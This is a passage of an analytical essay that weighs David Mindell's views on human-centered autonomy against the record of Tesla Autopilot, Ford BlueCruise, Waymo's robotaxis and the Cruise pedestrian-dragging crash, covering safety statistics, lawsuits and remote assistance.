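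NHTSA's comparison of Autopilot with other carmakers' systems supports Mindell more. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then shut its own steering off, which the agency thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The rival systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering without the driver having to do anything else. That is close to what Mindell asks for, a machine that a person can correct without a formal handover. The agency called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with such a permissive system.

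These figures don't give a crash rate, and they can't show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than driving without it. Tesla mostly hears about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off airbags.

In July 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reported no convincing evidence that systems combining automatic steering and speed control prevent crashes. Its earlier research found that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Emergency braking reverses the roles, because the person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes, which it can do without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. It is the part of human-centered autonomy with the best evidence behind it. Mindell favored it too, and mentioned at Google that his Volvo would brake if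 he was about to hit the car in front.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its roughly two million US cars with Autopilot and strengthened the warnings with a software update. NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update worked. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis supported the update.

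Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that handles city streets and highways. It had 1.48 million subscriptions worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber*. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the system's crashes in poor visibility, and in October 2025 it opened another into cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. In April 2026, the agency closed a narrower case about a feature that drives an empty car across a parking lot to its owner. The electric-car news site Electrek reported that the agency had found 159 incidents and no injuries.

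The courts have had to divide the blame. In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while his Model S was on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The $243 million verdict against the company included $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

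Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July 2026, when several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

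### The false summit

One reading of this record is that driver assistance will not lead to full autonomy. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called the attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one a "false summit". The company argued that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because that exposes situations that a human supervisor "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo named no rival, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* took the remark as aimed at Full Self-Driving. Waymo also has an interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favor a company with its long head start.

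Waymo's claim is about how to reach full autonomy, which was never Mindell's goal. It counts more against Tesla's plan, and against Rajkumar's expectation that cars would become fully autonomous one feature at a time, than against Mindell's perfect five. Waymo agrees with Mindell that people quietly correct many small failures. He concludes that the car should keep its human driver, while Waymo concludes that engineers must remove the driver to find out what the failures are.

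Mindell's view of the Autopilot crashes has to be inferred from comments he made in October 2015, days after Tesla released the system. He thought the problems with the release had more to do with testing and release policy than with how to automate a car, and that carmakers should not test unfinished software on customers at highway speed. He also said that engineers had designed handovers of control well in some fields and badly in others. These comments suggest he would see Autopilot as a poor example of human-centered autonomy, and its crashes as the result of a company neglecting the human part.

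NHTSA's comparison with rival systems partly supports him. But a hasty release can't explain the whole record. NHTSA found the same pattern of crashes on every version of Tesla's hardware, years after the release. Google's test drivers had the same attention problem before the release, and Uber's had it afterward.

A better test is a car that tracks its driver's eyes, as Leonard and colleagues recommended in 2020. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on highways, does this. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's screen, and each brief glance at the road reset the timer that should have set off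 an alarm. In Philadelphia, where the driver was also drunk and speeding through a work zone, the system could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. In both cases the driver of the vehicle ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, so attentive people could still avoid obstacles that the automation failed to avoid.

Ford could fix these particular faults, and the NTSB has recommended that its monitoring system add up short distractions over time and distinguish a driver looking at a phone from one looking at the road. Two crashes also don't show how many others the cameras prevented. Better monitoring may well make driver assistance safer for people who are supposed to be watching the road.

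Driver monitoring helps less with the driver Mindell had in mind, who has permission to text. The monitor can detect that the driver is looking away, but that is already expected when texting is allowed. Safety then depends on whether the car can keep driving until the driver is ready to take over, as Mindell thought the Air France jet should have kept flying, or else stop somewhere safe. Texting is too dangerous to allow if the car can't do this. But if it can do so reliably, the driver's attention is no longer needed to keep the car safe, and much of the case against letting that driver sleep disappears.

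## How robotaxis compare with what Mindell expected

Waymo's robotaxis avoid the handover problem because nobody aboard ever has to drive. In 2015 Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that cars like these would find niches in places such as Disney World, college campuses and senior centers. That year he also told Guarino that regulators would never approve one without a "big red stop button", that no system with a sleeping occupant had a proven safety record, and that the market would sort out the rival approaches over the next ten years. He told MIT News the same year that people were not comfortable ceding driving to a "big, opaque corporation", and that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful one.

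Mindell, John Leonard and Erik Stayton made more precise predictions in a 2020 brief. They expected widespread service with no safety driver aboard to take at least a decade, and longer in rural areas and places with hard winters. It would spread region by region and create jobs in managing vehicles remotely, though the quality of those jobs was uncertain. They also expected highly automated transport to thrive in later decades. Mindell's view had shifted somewhat since 2015, when he called full automation "a loser of an approach" in other fields.

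### From niches to cities

Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had already carried hundreds of thousands of riders that year, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By mid-November it provided more than half a million trips a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

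Mindell therefore greatly underestimated where driverless cars could operate. He expected them to fill niches such as campuses, where conditions hardly change, but they now drive in central San Francisco. He was right that they would need limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Before launching in Germany, Waymo planned to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

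Waymo has also had to narrow those limits. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after the cars entered construction zones, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. The company called the restriction temporary.

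Construction zones fit Mindell's argument well, because the layout can change overnight and make a map wrong. But engineers had foreseen them, and Google's test car was already obeying a construction worker's sign in 2015. Engineers can know about a type of hazard and still fail to handle all its variations.

A robotaxi has no driver to take over at the edge of Mindell's cloud, so the company has to keep it inside. When the cloud shrinks, as it did with the freeway ban, riders lose part of the service.

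The 2020 brief has proved more accurate than the 2015 interviews. Robotaxis did spread region by region, mostly in mild climates, although Waymo began service in Denver, which has snowy winters, in September 2026. The main forecast can't be judged until 2030, and the result will depend on what counts as "widespread". By late November, Waymo's cars were driving about 6 million miles a week, or roughly one of every 10,000 miles Americans drive.

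Mindell returned to the subject in a book on technology and jobs. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from it, Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2022) estimated that driverless trucks would be in limited use by 2030 and that driverless passenger cars would probably not arrive any sooner. They treated Uber's sale of its driverless unit in late 2020 as a "telling shift" by the industry from robotaxis to logistics. That reading looks wrong now, since robotaxis have since grown quickly. The book came out before most of Waymo's expansion, so it doesn't show what Mindell thinks of the present service.

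The market has not settled the question in the ten years Mindell gave it. Far more people still drive than ride in robotaxis, and many of them pay for driver assistance. At the end of 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in November it was still reporting only "over half a million". The success of driver assistance only partly supports Mindell, however, because most of the systems carmakers sell require the driver to supervise constantly, the arrangement that failed in the Autopilot crashes.

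### The safety record

In 2015 Mindell asked who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. Waymo now publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it reports.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
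|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers, and releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its crash figures come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, and Waymo weights them toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. The analysis counts Waymo's crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside the car.

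The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about Waymo's safety on freeways, and it doesn't adjust for time of day. It also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car's behavior contributed. This omission matters for Mindell's argument about small failures, because a car that stops oddly could cause a crash between other vehicles without being hit. The comparison does count crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped car.

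The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with a reported injury, against 169 expected, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. The figures don't show how often the Waymo car was in front.

Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths alone, and the company doesn't attempt one. Americans die on the road a little more than once per 100 million miles, so average driving would produce only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. Even a record of zero would be hard to distinguish from luck. Mindell's fear about tiny flaws multiplied across a whole country could therefore still come true, although the low number of serious injuries makes that less likely.

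A fairer test of Mindell's alternative would compare Waymo with attentive drivers in cars with good emergency braking. The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate the same way. The closest substitute is a study that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which usually have better safety features than older cars. The drivers of those cars could still be drunk or distracted, but the result makes it hard to attribute Waymo's advantage to its newer cars.

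There is now strong evidence that a car can do better than the average driver on city streets in these five areas without anyone aboard to correct it.

### Sleeping passengers and public trust

Waymo's mileage largely resolves Mindell's point about sleep, because the car drives the same way whether its passenger is awake, asleep or absent. Nobody has published a separate crash rate for sleeping riders, however, and a sleeping passenger can't report a problem or ask the car to pull over.

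The trouble tends to come at the end of the trip. If a passenger doesn't get out or answer a call, someone has to find out whether they are asleep or seriously ill. A taxi driver could turn around and try to wake them. San Francisco officials complained in early 2023 that Cruise, a rival robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had called 911 about unresponsive passengers who turned out to be sleeping.

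The stop button matters less than Mindell expected. He was right that riders would keep some control like this, since Waymo's riders can tell the car to pull over, much as riders could in Google's 2015 prototype. But California's rules for driverless testing focus more on people outside the car, and require a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator.

His forecast about trust is harder to judge. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motorists' association, 13 percent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and 61 percent said they would be afraid. Yet people take half a million robotaxi trips a week. Both can be true because a robotaxi company needs only a minority of willing customers in each city. Mindell seems to have been right that many people would be uncomfortable, but wrong to expect their discomfort to keep the service small.

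### Where the people are

Mindell asks where the people are. At Waymo, some work in remote assistance, and the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that some of these workers are in the Philippines. Others look after the cars in person. Autor and colleagues describe technicians who clean and calibrate sensors, a job that doesn't require a four-year degree. They also expected some former drivers to move into control rooms.

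Remote assistance begins when the car meets something it can't interpret with enough confidence, such as a street that may or may not be closed. The car sends a question to a worker, who looks at its camera views and can answer, mark a lane as closed or propose a path around an obstacle. Waymo says the software then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and can reject it. The software controls the steering and brakes throughout.

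Remote help works when the car has time to wait. It can't help when a child runs into the road, because the car has to brake before a remote worker could understand the scene. The worker also sees only what the cameras show, and usually joins after the situation has begun. The car also has to detect that it needs help and send a request before the worker can respond.

California's figures give some idea of how often the cars need this help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops across 4.08 million rides and 33.3 million miles from July to September 2026. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles.

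The per-ride figure overstates how often a passenger's ride depends on help, because almost 48 percent of the miles had no rider aboard and some of the stops must have happened on those miles. If stops are spread evenly over the miles, a passenger on an average trip of 4.25 miles would encounter one on about 2 rides in 100.

Over the quarter, the total averaged a little more than one stop a minute across the state. As an illustration, if each stop took five minutes of a worker's time, about six workers would be busy at any moment. A small remote staff can therefore serve a large fleet of robotaxis, whereas the Predator needed a large staff.

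The figures show that Waymo's cars still depend on people during operation. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so help increased in proportion to the miles driven. But a stop doesn't mean that a person prevented a crash. The car may have needed only a quick confirmation, or it may have been stuck until someone found a way out. The count doesn't separate these cases, and it may miss help given while a car keeps moving.

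The empty miles are also a problem for Mindell's preference for a person aboard. For nearly half of Waymo's driving in California, there was no passenger to help. Putting someone in the car for those miles would mean hiring a driver, which would remove much of the economic case for a robotaxi.

When Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor and could stop the car. Such monitors have the same boring job as Uber's operator in Tempe, so they may not be paying attention. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor in January 2026. By October its Houston zone covered about 250 square miles, roughly the area Waymo was adding in a week.

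### The Cruise dragging and the San Francisco blackout

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet with her body partly underneath. An engineering report commissioned by Cruise's lawyers concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

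This crash is the strongest argument for having a person in the car. Remote assistance didn't help, because the software started moving the car without waiting for an answer. A driver would have heard the impact and known that the woman had not vanished. Cruise's engineers had also programmed the car to clear the road after a crash, which is a sensible general rule but was terrible in this situation. Mindell warned about this kind of judgment made in advance.

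One crash isn't enough evidence that human drivers would do better overall, and a human driver caused the first collision and fled. Cruise could change the rule for its whole fleet, which nobody can do for human drivers. But the company damaged its own chance of recovering. The California DMV suspended its permits later that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Mindell's phrase about an opaque corporation fits Cruise closely, although the service ended because of regulators and the company's owner, not because customers refused to ride.

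Mindell also discussed broken traffic lights, saying in an EconTalk passage quoted on Overcoming Bias that people "have a way to kind of muddle through those situations". On December 20, 2025, a power failure tested how Waymo's cars would cope when it put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars blocked some intersections, and Waymo suspended service that evening.

Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights. The company says its software treats them as four-way stops and that its cars got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers.

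An average of one request a minute is a poor guide to a day like that, because a staff large enough for ordinary traffic can be far too small when the same problem affects hundreds of cars at once. Requests don't queue when cars have drivers, since each car already has someone to make the decision. Mindell was right about that advantage, and his example turned out to be a good one.

The blackout is still an odd argument for more human involvement, because the cars could often cross intersections by themselves and some were delayed by waiting for a person's approval. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power failures so that they could proceed with less delay. If that works, fewer people will be needed in the next blackout, though a problem that the software can't handle could still leave a whole fleet waiting for help.
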